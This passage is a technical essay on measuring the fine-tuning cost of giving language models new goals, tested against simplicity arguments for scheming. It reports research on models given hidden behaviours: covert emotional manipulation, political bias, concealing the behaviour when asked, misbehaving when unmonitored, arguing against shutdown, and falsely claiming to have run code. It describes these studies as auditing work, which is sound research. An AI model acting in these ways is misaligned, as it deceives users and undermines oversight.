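In the maze, researchers had to work out the network's goals after it was trained, whereas in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) chose the objectives themselves. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. They wanted to find out which tools help an automated investigator discover such behaviours, but the models are also useful here because we know which behaviour each was trained to have.

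Some of the behaviours resemble goals. One version covertly steers conversations towards an emotional bond so that users become attached to it. Another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests when it discusses policy. Others are manners, such as flattering the user or becoming steadily peppier as a conversation goes on. Every behaviour was trained with the same recipe, a rank-64 adapter trained either on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, or on 40,000 documents that described PRISM-4 as having it. Because the recipe didn't vary, the results can't show whether a goal takes more training than a manner. They do show that the same budget is enough for both, so the fact that this budget suffices is no evidence that a model has been given a goal.

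Sheshadri and colleagues generated 50 scenarios to test each model's behaviour and had another language model score the replies. All 56 models displayed their behaviour more strongly than the untrained model. For the models trained on conversations, this is a fairly weak test of a goal, because the scenarios came from nearly the same procedure as the training conversations. The models trained on documents provide better evidence. They found that training on documents about PRISM-4 was enough to produce the behaviour in a model prompted to act as PRISM-4. Such a model isn't just copying the form of its examples, although it may be playing a character it has read about. The prompt, which isn't part of the adapter, may also contribute to the behaviour.

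Many of the models readily confessed their hidden behaviour when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained a second adapter to make them conceal it, and added it to the first. The second adapter's training data also included 1,000 demonstrations of the original behaviour, so even the models trained on documents eventually saw examples of it. The combined change therefore contains at least two dispositions, and it would be a mistake to attribute its whole size to one of them, such as the desire for an emotional bond.

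Fine-tuning can easily teach a model something unintended. In one of the two methods for training concealment, an average of 11.2% of the training pairs accidentally contained a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been. As a result, models went on to write the user's next message themselves in about a fifth of the conversations that Sheshadri and colleagues scanned. After they corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in the worst-affected model fell from 66.3% to 0.6% on a targeted test. Three of the retrained models kept an average of 95.4% of the original model's performance on four tests of following instructions, though they sometimes made up facts and went off on tangents. For these models, the claim that capabilities stayed intact is approximately true.

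### Measured costs are upper bounds

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-64 adapter has 524,288 parameters, or about 8.4 million bits at 16 bits each, and a large model has hundreds of matrices. The adapter's size is a poor estimate of how complex flattery is, because Sheshadri and colleagues wanted an adapter that reliably worked and had no reason to look for the smallest one.

Even researchers who look for the shortest change that works can't know they have found it, because any working change gives only an upper bound on the minimum length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge this for their own measurements. They also show how much the method matters. They adapted Olmo 3 to mathematics problems by training only its output layer, which other researchers had proposed as a test of how superficial an adaptation is. The result was neither short nor accurate compared with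 what other methods achieved.

This is a serious problem for comparing two goals. Let $U$ be the measured cost of a goal, $K$ the true minimum and $s$ the excess, so that $U = K + s$ and $s$ can't be negative. For honesty ($h$) and stamps ($t$),

$$U_h - U_t = (K_h - K_t) + (s_h - s_t).$$

Suppose researchers measure 60 bits for honesty and 45 for stamps. The true minimums could be 25 and 30, which would make honesty the simpler goal by 5 bits, although it measured as more complex by 15. The ranking is reliable only if the measurements exceed the true minimums by nearly the same amount for both goals, or if the true difference between the goals is much larger than any difference in that excess. Neither condition is likely to hold by default. The training data for one goal may be cleaner, or the researchers may have spent longer tuning the settings for it. If Carlsmith's pointer estimate in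 *Simplicity arguments*, a part of *Scheming AIs*, is right, the true difference is at most 50 bits, while a single adapter parameter often takes up 16.

A proper comparison would need a lower bound on one of the costs. Showing that stamps are simpler than honesty would require proving that no change smaller than 45 bits can make the model honest. No general method exists for proving this about a particular goal, but a counting argument gives a lower bound for most goals in a large family. If a technique can give a model any one of $2^{20}$ distinct goals, then more than half of them need at least 19 bits, for the same reason as in the toy model. It is therefore easier to bound the typical cost of a large family of goals than to rank two of its members.

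The size of the smallest change that works also depends on how well it has to work. In the toy model, a change of goal either happens or it doesn't, but in practice researchers have to choose a threshold for success. A goal that seems to need only a small change at 60% success may need a large one at 95%. Comparing two goals requires equivalent thresholds, and it isn't obvious what "equivalent" means for goals as different as honesty and stamp collecting.

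The answer can also depend on the unit used to measure the change. Wang and colleagues recommend moving a fine-tuned model part of the way back towards the original by averaging the two sets of weights. With an adapter, this means multiplying its effect by a number between zero and one. They do this to reduce side effects, but it is also a quick way to look for a smaller change. It reduces the size of the weight change but not the number of parameters in the adapter.

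### When the smallest change contains only the goal

Suppose researchers somehow found the smallest change. Would its size be the complexity of the new goal, given the model? Let $M$ be the original model, $M'$ the changed one and $g'$ the new goal. Suppose there is a program $r$ that can read a goal off a model, and a program $w$ that can write a chosen goal into one. Then, apart from a few bits for joining programs together,

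$$K(g' \mid M) \le K(M' \mid M) + K(r)$$

and, if $M'$ is the model that $w$ produces,

$$K(M' \mid M) \le K(g' \mid M) + K(w).$$

The first line holds because anyone who has the original model and a description of the change can construct the new model and read off its goal. The second holds because anyone who has the original model and a description of the goal can write that goal into the model. If $r$ and $w$ are both short, the smallest change and the goal must have almost the same complexity. In the toy model they are very short, since reading a goal means looking in the slot and writing one means overwriting the number there.

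Nobody has a short program that reads off a real language model's goal. Fine-tuning can write a goal into a model, and the code for it is fairly short, but it takes examples as its input. Turning "collect stamps" into suitable examples takes further work, and the examples contain a lot of detail unrelated to the goal. The maze-solver tracked the cheese in at least 11 channels and probably elsewhere, so a thorough rewrite of its goal would also have to deal with each of these places.

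Goals can still be compared if the writing program is long. If it adds 5,000 bits to the measured complexity of every goal, the differences between goals are still right. The comparison fails if the number of added bits varies between goals, for example because stamp collecting takes one change while honesty takes several. And if Belrose and Pope are right that a goal is only a convenient summary of many habits, there may be no short program $r$. The smallest change would still have a definite size, but that size would measure a collection of habits.

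### The complexity that simplicity arguments need

The complexity in Hubinger's and Carlsmith's arguments is $K(g \mid W, O)$, which takes only the world model and the optimization procedure as given. Fine-tuning starts from a model that has a goal or some other dispositions already. At best, therefore, it measures

$$K(g' \mid W, O, g),$$

where $g$ stands for whatever the model was disposed to do before. Having $g$ available can make the description of $g'$ much shorter. Suppose someone has disconnected the toy model's goal slot while it held the number for honesty. Reconnecting it makes the model honest again for one bit. In an otherwise identical model whose disconnected slot holds the number for stamps, honesty costs 21 bits: 20 to overwrite the number and one to reconnect the slot.

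Something like this happens in language models. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), Kane, Jiao and colleagues trained five versions of an 8-billion-parameter model to misbehave, each in one way, when told in their instructions that nobody would review the reply. For instance, one left out obvious risks and another argued against its own shutdown. Five control models received the same kind of instructions but always behaved well. Ten techniques for provoking the hidden behaviour without its trigger failed to distinguish the two groups.

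Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned all ten models on 450 blatant examples of the relevant misbehaviour, leaving out the statement about reviews and updating only a random 5% of the parameters. In each of the five pairs, the model with the hidden behaviour then showed it more strongly than its control. The difference depended on the number of trainable parameters. With too few, neither model learned anything, and with too many, both learned the behaviour. The two models in a pair had the same origin and presumably very similar knowledge of the world, so most of the difference in how large a change they needed must have come from their dispositions.

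Kane and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven AuditBench models, using examples related to the planted behaviour but not identical to it. For a model sceptical of AI regulation, the examples dismissed safety checks and called for rapid deployment. The AuditBench models still learned these behaviours more readily than the model they were made from. In the toy model, a new goal whose number is close to the old one takes little fine-tuning to reach, for a similar reason.

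Kane and colleagues also found that some behaviours required updating more parameters than others in a single model that nobody had trained for the purpose. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express apparent distress after several turns of certain conversations. Updating 5% of the adapter's parameters made it do so about as strongly as updating all of them. Answering English questions in Greek, or mentioning birds in almost every sentence, took at least 25%. Gemma presumably has well-developed concepts of both Greek and birds, so the toy model is wrong to assign every listed concept the same cost. A disposition close to what the model already does seems to require fewer updated parameters than one that merely uses familiar concepts. This evidence is about behaviours rather than goals. Kane and colleagues also tested few behaviours and didn't establish how often their method gives false results.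 But if goals work in the same way, a low fine-tuning cost could mean that the model already tended towards the new goal, however complex that goal is.

Simplicity arguments also concern the moment a goal forms, which may be long before anyone fine-tunes the finished model. Suppose the toy model acquired its goal early in training, when its table was still nearly empty. Stamps would then have required 100 bits and honesty 10,000, so a preference for simplicity would have strongly favoured stamps. Fine-tuning the finished model would require 20 bits for either goal and would not reveal this difference. If the goal formed only after the table was complete, the equal figures would be the right ones, and a preference for simplicity would favour neither goal. Carlsmith assumes the model already has a good world model, which fits goals that form late.

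Finally, researchers measure fine-tuning costs in bits, parameters or examples, but training may favour simplicity in some other sense. Carlsmith describes what he calls simplicity realism, the view that simplicity is an objective property that all these measures track imperfectly. Someone who accepts this view can treat almost any careful measurement as evidence about what training favours. Carlsmith sees some merit in the view but doesn't want to assume it. Without that assumption, researchers would have to show that their measure captures the kind of simplicity that training favours.

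## Cost counted in parameters and program length

In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) asked how many numbers training has to set correctly for a network to solve a problem. Their toy example has 1,000 parameters in ten groups of 100. The first group must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on. From any solution, one can move in 990 independent directions without breaking a requirement. The problem's intrinsic dimension is the number of directions that remain, which is ten.

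Nobody can calculate this number for a realistic network, so Li and colleagues estimate it by training. If the network has $D$ parameters with starting values $\theta_0$, they set

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz,$$

where $z$ is a list of $d$ trainable numbers and $P$ is a frozen random matrix with $D$ rows and $d$ columns. Changing one entry of $z$ moves the whole network along one fixed random direction. They raise $d$ until the network reaches 90% of the score of a normally trained one. In the toy problem, this happens at $d = 10$, as it should.

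A network with 199,210 parameters that recognises handwritten digits needed a $d$ of only about 750. The network can be rebuilt from those 750 numbers and two short random seeds, which regenerate $\theta_0$ and $P$. Together they take 3.2 kilobytes, compared with 793 kilobytes for the full list of parameters.

Because $\theta_0$ is random rather than trained, the 750 numbers contain everything the network has learned about digits. The same method works for games, and Li and colleagues found that playing Pong from the screen is about as hard as sorting small photographs into categories. But that result doesn't separate the goal of winning from the skill of playing, because a network that plays to lose also has to track the ball and would presumably need about as many numbers.

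Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, started from a pre-trained model instead, so they measured a task's complexity conditional on that model. Fine-tuning RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of parameters, to judge whether two sentences were paraphrases required only 207 numbers. The smaller and older BERT-Base required 1,608 for the same task. Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret this count, the intrinsic dimension, as the length of the task's shortest description given the model, although their method yields only an upper bound.

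Aghajanyan and colleagues also pre-trained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and measured the dimension of six tasks every 10,000 updates. The dimension fell steadily, even though pre-training never included those tasks. The tasks stayed the same, so the decrease must reflect what the model had learned. Larger pre-trained models also tended to have lower dimensions, whereas in Li and colleagues' initially untrained networks a 24-fold difference in size changed the dimension by a factor of only 1.33. Extra parameters seem to help because a larger model learns more in pre-training, although the comparison used existing models whose training methods also differed.

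The 90% threshold is less demanding than it looks. If full fine-tuning gets 85% of yes-or-no questions right, the target is 76.5%. Random guessing already gets 50%, so reaching the target takes only about 76% of full fine-tuning's improvement over guessing.

### Thirteen parameters

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring how much of the gap between the pre-trained and the fully fine-tuned model closes when only some randomly chosen parameters are trained. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. A logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off, fits this relationship across several kinds of task and model. The curve has no obvious point where the model counts as having learned the task. At 16 bits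 each, 100 parameters take 1,600 bits and 10,000 take 160,000, so requiring nearly all of the gap to be closed instead of half can raise the measured cost a hundredfold.

Ordinary adapters can't get this small. Ward, Riechers and Shai used a rank-1 adapter on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to recover 73–90% of the reasoning performance of full training, but even a rank-1 adapter has many parameters when the model is large. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) put the minimum size of an ordinary adapter at about three million parameters for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

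Their own method, TinyLoRA, can go down to one. Any weight matrix $W$ is a sum of simple pieces, each of which detects one direction in the incoming activations and adds one direction to the outgoing ones. TinyLoRA takes the two strongest pieces and learns only how to remix them:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_i v_i P_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ contain the two pieces, the $P_i$ are frozen random two-by-two matrices, and the $v_i$ are the trained numbers. Many weight matrices in the network can share the same $v_i$, which keeps the total count of trained numbers small.

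Morris and colleagues applied this to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already post-trained model, and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. They compared reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers, with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions.

| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
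| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. According to Morris and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform as well.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the untrained model's score. In another experiment, which used harder training problems, Morris and colleagues list the same untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K and the 13-parameter version at 91.8%, an improvement of 3.6 points rather than 15. They took the 88.2% from another group's paper, so the two evaluations may have differed. If differences in how questions were asked or answers were checked explain the 12-point gap between the baselines, part of the 15-point improvement may come from learning to present answers in the expected form.

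Harder tests leave more room for improvement. Averaged over GSM8K and five other sets of mathematics problems, the model scored 40.3% untrained, 50.1% with 13 trained parameters, 53.2% with 196 and 55.2% after full training. Training 13 parameters produced about two thirds of the improvement from full training.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the mathematical knowledge and only had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer solutions. They also found that Qwen models need roughly a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to perform equally well, and mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pre-training. Both points support the view that a low cost reflects what the model already has. But they only experimented on mathematics, and leave open whether other subjects would give similar results.

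### Why parameter counts mislead

The amount of information a parameter can hold depends on its precision. Thirteen parameters take up 208 bits at 16-bit precision and 416 bits at 32-bit precision, and a single parameter with enough digits could store an entire book. Precision also affects how well training works. In updates of less than a kilobyte to a smaller Qwen model, Morris and colleagues got better results from 32-bit parameters than from twice as many 16-bit ones. The two updates take up the same number of bytes, but counting parameters would make the 32-bit one look half as large.

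The frozen parts of a method can also add to its program length. TinyLoRA's 13 numbers work only with the strongest pieces of the model's own matrices and with particular random matrices. The pieces add no bits if the model is given, and a seed regenerates the random matrices. The seed adds almost no bits as long as nobody selects it for its results. If researchers tried 1,024 seeds and kept the best one, identifying it would take ten bits, about 5% of the 208 bits in the 13 numbers. Morris and colleagues average over three seeds, so their result doesn't have this problem.

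Specifying which parameters to train can add much more to the program length. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) compares training in random directions with pruning, which sets a network's smallest parameters to zero and then fine-tunes the others. Pruned networks often performed well with fewer remaining parameters than the random method needed. But rebuilding a pruned network also requires knowing which parameters remain. Identifying 750 of 199,210 parameters takes about 7,100 bits, or more than nine bits each, before specifying any of their values. When Donoway and colleagues choose parameters at random, a seed can replace this list.

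The same paper points out that the measured dimension depends on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training. Training may fail to find a good solution even when one exists among the settings that $d$ numbers can produce.

The difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning is larger still. Morris and colleagues attribute it to differences in the information each method provides. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce every detail of a worked solution, including many details of wording that don't affect whether the answer is right. In reinforcement learning, the only information about success is the reward, which is at most one bit per attempt. Their GSM8K experiment used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the set, so the model received at most 90,000 bits of reward. If this explanation is right,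 the larger supervised updates partly store irrelevant details, and their size overstates the complexity of solving the problems.

Two training methods can lead to similar behaviour but change the weights in different ways. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that adapters and full fine-tuning produce weight matrices with very different structure. Any measure of the change in the weights therefore partly reflects the training method.

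Another problem arises when the update is larger than the data that produced it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues discuss work by Liu and others, who compressed the difference between a pre-trained and a fine-tuned model to about one bit per parameter and took this as a sign of how little fine-tuning adds. For SmolLM3, which has three billion parameters, that comes to $3 \times 10^9$ bits, but the largest dataset that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used takes only $3 \times 10^7$ bits. Someone who has the original model could store the dataset instead of the update and repeat the training, getting the fine-tuned model from a description a hundred times shorter.

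### Data, adapters and prompts as programs

Since a change can be written down as a set of parameters or as a set of examples, it makes sense to use whichever description is shortest. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do this by treating every way of adapting a model as a computer program. They define a task $T$ by its possible inputs and outputs, how likely each input is, and a rule for scoring each answer. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The task's complexity at score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least $\delta$:

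$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

The conditional version gives the program free access to a model's weights $\theta$:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The difference between the two is the information the model contains about the task. For GSM8K, for example, $C(T_{90\%})$ would be the length of the shortest program that solves 90% of the problems without a language model. That program would have to include code for understanding English and planning several steps of arithmetic. With a language model available, the program can leave out nearly all of that code.

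Fine-tuning cost can be low either because the task is simple and has a short program even without the model, or because the task is complex but familiar and has a short program only when the program can use the model.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues build programs in three ways. Data programs contain training examples, fine-tune the model on them, and then use it to answer the test questions. The model itself compresses the examples, so text it predicts well takes few bits. A token to which the model gives a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. Adapter programs contain the trained values of an adapter, normally at 16 bits each, although one variant also learns how many parameters to use and how precisely to store them. Prompt programs contain a compressed text with a few worked examples and sometimes an explanation of the task, and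 place it before each test question.

All three also need code, which counts towards the total. The code takes about 2,800 bits for data programs, 3,700 for prompt programs and 8,400 for adapters. Python and its libraries aren't counted, as if they were part of the computer. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that someone could cheat by moving a whole program into a library, and say they don't do this. A script for TinyLoRA would probably be at least as long as one for an ordinary adapter, so its 208 bits of parameters would make up only about 2% of the program.

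The cost is the length of the finished program, however much data or effort went into finding it. For example, an adapter program doesn't have to include the 395,000 problems used to train it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* instead counts the bits that a model learns from its training data.

### What short programs achieved

On GSM8K, the pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. The shortest programs generally used prompts. If this one did, 3,704 of its bits were code, and the other 654, about 82 bytes, were specific to the task and described mathematics problems.

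For translation from English to French, a program of 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. Much longer programs were needed for IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precisely checkable instructions, such as to write only in lower case or avoid commas. All three models reached their best IFEval scores with slightly more than $10^7$ bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

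Lengthening the program eventually improves the score only slightly. The larger version of Olmo 3 scored 72.2% on GSM8K with a 4,358-bit program and 78.4% with a program of about 1.2 million bits, which is about 275 times as long. Much longer programs did not improve the score substantially.

This trade-off matters for the dispute over the superficial alignment hypothesis, Zhou et al.'s view that models get nearly all their knowledge and capabilities from pre-training. Critics discussed by Vergara-Browne et al., including Raghavendra et al. and Lambert, took the hypothesis to imply that performance should level off after a little fine-tuning, but found that it kept improving on many tasks. Vergara-Browne et al. restate the hypothesis as a claim that, for many tasks that are complex without a model, a short program can reach a high score if it can use the model. This version allows the last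 few points to require a much longer program.

Chen and others raised a different objection. They defined superficial knowledge as what a model can show when only its output layer is adapted, and found that such knowledge wasn't enough for reasoning tasks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that a change elsewhere in the network can be just as short, so there is no reason to look only at that layer.

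Their restatement is clearer, but it leaves "short" and "high" undefined. They found no principled way to set the two limits, so they report the whole trade-off between program length and score. Without fixed limits, a defender of the hypothesis could respond to almost any result by allowing a longer program or accepting a lower score. They also cannot measure how complex the tasks are without a model, because that would require finding the shortest program that solves mathematics problems from scratch.

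Vergara-Browne and colleagues got at most 1.1% on GSM8K from a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with random weights, compared with 67.6% after pre-training. This doesn't prove that no short program can do well on GSM8K, but it fits the common-sense view that word problems are hard without any knowledge of language. The untrained network reached 26.6% on IFEval. That score may partly reflect rules that can be satisfied without understanding, such as avoiding commas.

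### Before and after post-training

Post-training greatly reduced the program length needed for the same tasks. The pre-trained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed a program of $5 \times 10^6$ bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and $2.5 \times 10^7$ bits on IFEval. For the post-trained version, programs longer than about $10^4$ bits barely improved its scores. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best scores, from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval.

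The post-training data of both models included the training data for GSM8K and IFEval, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain the effect. A model already trained on these kinds of problem needs fewer further instructions, whether or not post-training has made its hidden knowledge easier to reach. To separate the two explanations, they repeated the comparison on translation and on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but their main figures come from the two tasks with overlapping data.

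The largest figure for a pre-trained model also shows how loose an upper bound can be. SmolLM3 reached its best score on GSM8K only with a program of $5 \times 10^{10}$ bits, about the size of all its parameters at 16 bits each. The program presumably stores a fine-tuned copy of the model. But those weights came from training on a dataset that takes only about $3 \times 10^7$ bits to store. A program that contains the dataset and repeats the training should produce the same weights and would be more than a thousand times shorter.

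The length of the next change depends on the dispositions a model already has, as with the disconnected slot in the toy model. Comparing a goal's fine-tuning cost before and after post-training could show how much of a low cost is due to knowledge learned in pre-training and how much to dispositions added later.

### From tasks to goals

All these experiments measure how well a model performs a task, and higher scores on mathematics problems don't show that a model has acquired the goal of solving them. To apply the definition of task complexity to goals, researchers would have to change what counts as an input, an output and a good score.

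The input should be a situation, and the output should be everything the model does in it. For stamp collecting, the inputs should include unfamiliar situations, such as the closed dealer, where talking alone won't get the model any stamps. The prompt shouldn't mention stamps.

The score should separate the goal from the skill needed to reach it. One way is to compare the adapted model with the original model under two conditions: left alone, and told to pursue the goal. Let $a_0$ be its success when left alone, $a_1$ its success when told to collect stamps, and $a$ the adapted model's success without being told. Then

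$$s = \frac{a - a_0}{a_1 - a_0}$$

is 0 if the adaptation changed nothing and 1 if the model now collects stamps as well as it could when told to. If the original model gets a stamp in 5% of situations when left alone and 65% when told to, and the adapted model gets one in 50%, $s$ is 0.75. A model that is bad at finding stamps can still score highly, as long as it tries as hard as it would under instructions. The measure doesn't work if the model refuses the instruction, because then $a_1$ is hardly higher than $a_0$.

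It is less clear whether prompts should count as programs. The instruction "collect as many stamps as you can" would probably take only a few dozen bits after compression, in addition to the code. For a model that follows instructions, the prompt may be the shortest program that makes it collect stamps, and its length would be close to Carlsmith's estimate for a pointer. But the model would collect stamps because it is disposed to follow instructions, and it might stop as soon as it got a different one. To measure the cost of a lasting change, researchers should allow only programs that alter the weights.

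Comparing two goals also requires using the same model, target score and amount of searching for short programs for both. Repeating the search with different seeds and examples would roughly show how much the results vary, although every search could miss the same shorter program.

A goal may have a low fine-tuning cost because the model learned the relevant concept in pre-training, or because its old goal is easy to change. Fine-tuning a second model whose pre-training data left out the concept would measure the first effect, and fine-tuning the original model on unrelated material of the same length would measure the second.

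No published study appears to have measured a goal in this way. Kane and colleagues probably come closest, because they compare how much of a network they have to train to produce different dispositions, and they use both control models and control behaviours. Besides Gemma, they tested a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that sometimes falsely claims to have run code. Training 5% of its adapter produced this behaviour 64% as strongly as training the whole adapter. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts at the user and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an extensive search of prompts had found in this model.

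Kane and colleagues also fine-tuned each of their five models with planted behaviours on examples of all five behaviours. At 5%, four of the models learned their own planted behaviour almost as fully as with complete fine-tuning, and they learned none of the other behaviours as fully. None of the five models learned laziness well at 5%, not even the one trained to be lazy. Kane and colleagues suspect that the form of the task is responsible, since the model had to stop partway through a list, while the other behaviours appeared in ordinary prose. A measure of goal complexity could easily count this kind of difficulty with the output format as part of the goal.

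Their percentages can't be converted directly into description lengths. At 5%, an adapter with three million parameters would still have 150,000 trainable ones, which take 2.4 million bits at 16 bits each. The 450 training examples might be a much shorter description. If each had 200 tokens and the model could compress them to two bits per token, they would take 180,000 bits. If the examples are counted as the program, the planted model and its control receive programs of the same length, and the experiment shows which of them changes more. To measure a difference in bits, one would have to shrink the set of examples separately for each model until both only just reached the same score.

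## Cost counted in training examples and bits learned

How much information an example carries depends on what the model already predicts. The estimate of 180,000 bits for Kane and colleagues' 450 examples assumed 200 tokens per example and two bits per token. If the model already gave each token a probability of 99.9%, the examples would carry only about 130 bits, because text the model would have written anyway teaches it almost nothing. A single surprising answer can rule out most of what the model might otherwise have done.

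### Predict, pay, update

Prequential coding measures a training run in bits. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, by Elizabeth Donoway, Hailey Joren, Fabien Roger and Jan Leike, explains it with two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has a set of questions and answers, and Bob has only the questions. They have identical copies of a model and agree on every detail of how to train it. If the model assigns probability $p$ to the right answer to the first question, Alice can send that answer in about $-\log_2 p$ bits by using a code in which likely answers are short. Bob decodes it with his copy of the model. Both then train their copies on the answer in the same way and go on to the next question. After they train on the last answer, Bob has the same fine-tuned model as Alice, although she never sent him any parameters.

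Let $\theta_{i-1}$ be the model's parameters just before it trains on example $i$, and $\ell$ the number of bits that the right answer costs at that point. For $n$ examples, Alice sends

$$\text{MDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$$

bits. Some of them pay for surprises that training can't remove, such as an arbitrary choice between two equally good words. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract what $n$ new answers would cost under the final model $\theta^*$. Its average cost per new answer is the test loss, so the excess description length is

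$$\text{EDL} = \text{MDL} - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

This is their measure of the generalizable information the model has absorbed from the data. In the following made-up run of five examples, the final model has a test loss of 0.8 bits.

| Example | Probability of the right answer before the update | Bits sent | Bits above the final test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/64 | 6 | 5.2 |
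| 2 | 1/16 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Total | | 14 | 10 |

Alice sends 14 bits, sending five new answers would take 4 bits, and the EDL is 10 bits. If the model had given every right answer a probability of 1/2 from the start and ended with the same test loss, Alice would have sent 5 bits and the EDL would have been 1 bit. Both runs use five examples, but the model learns ten times as much in the first.

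Training often goes through the data several times. Bob can make the later passes without any more bits from Alice, but they can still lower the test loss. If they lowered it to 0.4 bits in the first run, the EDL would rise from 10 bits to 12.

Another method, variational coding, adds the number of bits needed to describe the parameters to the number needed to describe the data using those parameters. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), Blier and Ollivier showed in 2018 that this method often greatly overstates the total, and that prequential coding gives much tighter estimates.

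Alice's 14 bits and the training code are enough to turn the original model into the new one. Like the size of an adapter, they give an upper bound on the description length of the change, though only for someone who already has the five questions. The EDL isn't such a bound, because Bob couldn't rebuild the model from 10 bits. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) interprets a similar excess as the bits that describe the final model, but it subtracts the final model's loss on the training examples instead of its loss on new ones. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that a quantity of this kind, the prequential regret, is an upper bound on a description length of the trained parameters. However, the proof uses a code based on the training algorithm, which gives short descriptions to parameters that the algorithm often produces, even if their descriptions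 would be long in another code.

The choice between training examples and new ones matters if a model memorizes. Suppose the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions are coin tosses. Alice has to send about 1,000 bits, and after enough passes the model may have stored all of them in its weights. But it can't predict new tosses any better than before, so the EDL is about zero. (If memorizing made the model overconfident about new tosses, the EDL could be negative.) This is an advantage for measuring goals, because accidental details of the training data can make an adapter or a list of examples larger, but they don't add to the EDL unless they help to predict new examples.

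### Ten answers and 1,024 characters

Suppose a model can write as any of 1,024 characters and initially gives each the same probability. Each character gives a different combination of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether to return a lost wallet or flatter a friend. On the first question, 512 characters would say yes and 512 no, so Alice needs one bit to send the right answer, which rules out half of them. The second answer leaves 256 characters, the third 128, and the tenth only one, by which point Alice has sent ten bits. If the test consists of the same ten questions, the final model answers them perfectly, so the EDL is also ten bits.

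A full description of the chosen character might take many thousands of bits. Ten bits are enough to select the character because the model had already learned how each one would react to insults, money and everything else. Donoway and colleagues call this hypothesis collapse. It explains how a few examples can change a model's behaviour in situations the examples never mention.

Real models won't give all characters the same probability. For a learner that updates its probabilities exactly by Bayes' rule, the number of bits Alice sends depends only on the total initial probability of the characters whose answers match all of hers. A character with an initial probability of 1/4 takes at most 2 bits to select, and one with a probability of $2^{-30}$ takes at most 30. The number of bits therefore measures how improbable the new disposition was for this model. It would measure the disposition's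 complexity only if each additional bit of complexity halved the initial probability, as Hubinger assumes in his counting argument.

The formal version of hypothesis collapse, Proposition 5.2 in the same paper, is flawed because it assumes both that exactly one hypothesis fits the answer to a single example and that the hypotheses divide evenly among the possible answers. With 1,024 hypotheses and two possible answers, an even division leaves 512 hypotheses after the first example. Both assumptions can be true only if there are as many possible answers as hypotheses, and then the answer takes ten bits to send. Donoway and colleagues also write, incorrectly, that an answer's mutual information with the right hypothesis, meaning what it reveals about that hypothesis on average, can be large even when the answer's entropy is small. Mutual information can't exceed that entropy, so a yes-or-no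 answer reveals at most one bit on average.

A single yes-or-no answer can reveal more than one bit if it is surprising enough. If only one of the 1,024 characters would say yes to some question, a yes provides ten bits and identifies that character. But the chance of a yes is only 1 in 1,024, so the question yields about 0.011 bits on average.

Demonstrations for language models carry many bits simply because they are long. Zhou and colleagues' 1,000 examples averaged about 750 tokens each. At one bit per token, an example would carry 750 bits, enough for fifteen of the 50-bit pointers in Carlsmith's estimate. The small number of examples is therefore compatible with a change that takes 50 bits or one that takes hundreds of thousands.

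### Collecting facts and learning a format

If a model lacks what a task requires, examples have to supply it piece by piece. Donoway and colleagues compare this to collecting coupons that come in random packets. Suppose a task involves $K$ separate facts, one example is enough to learn a fact, and knowing it makes the answer $\Delta$ bits cheaper. After $n$ random examples,

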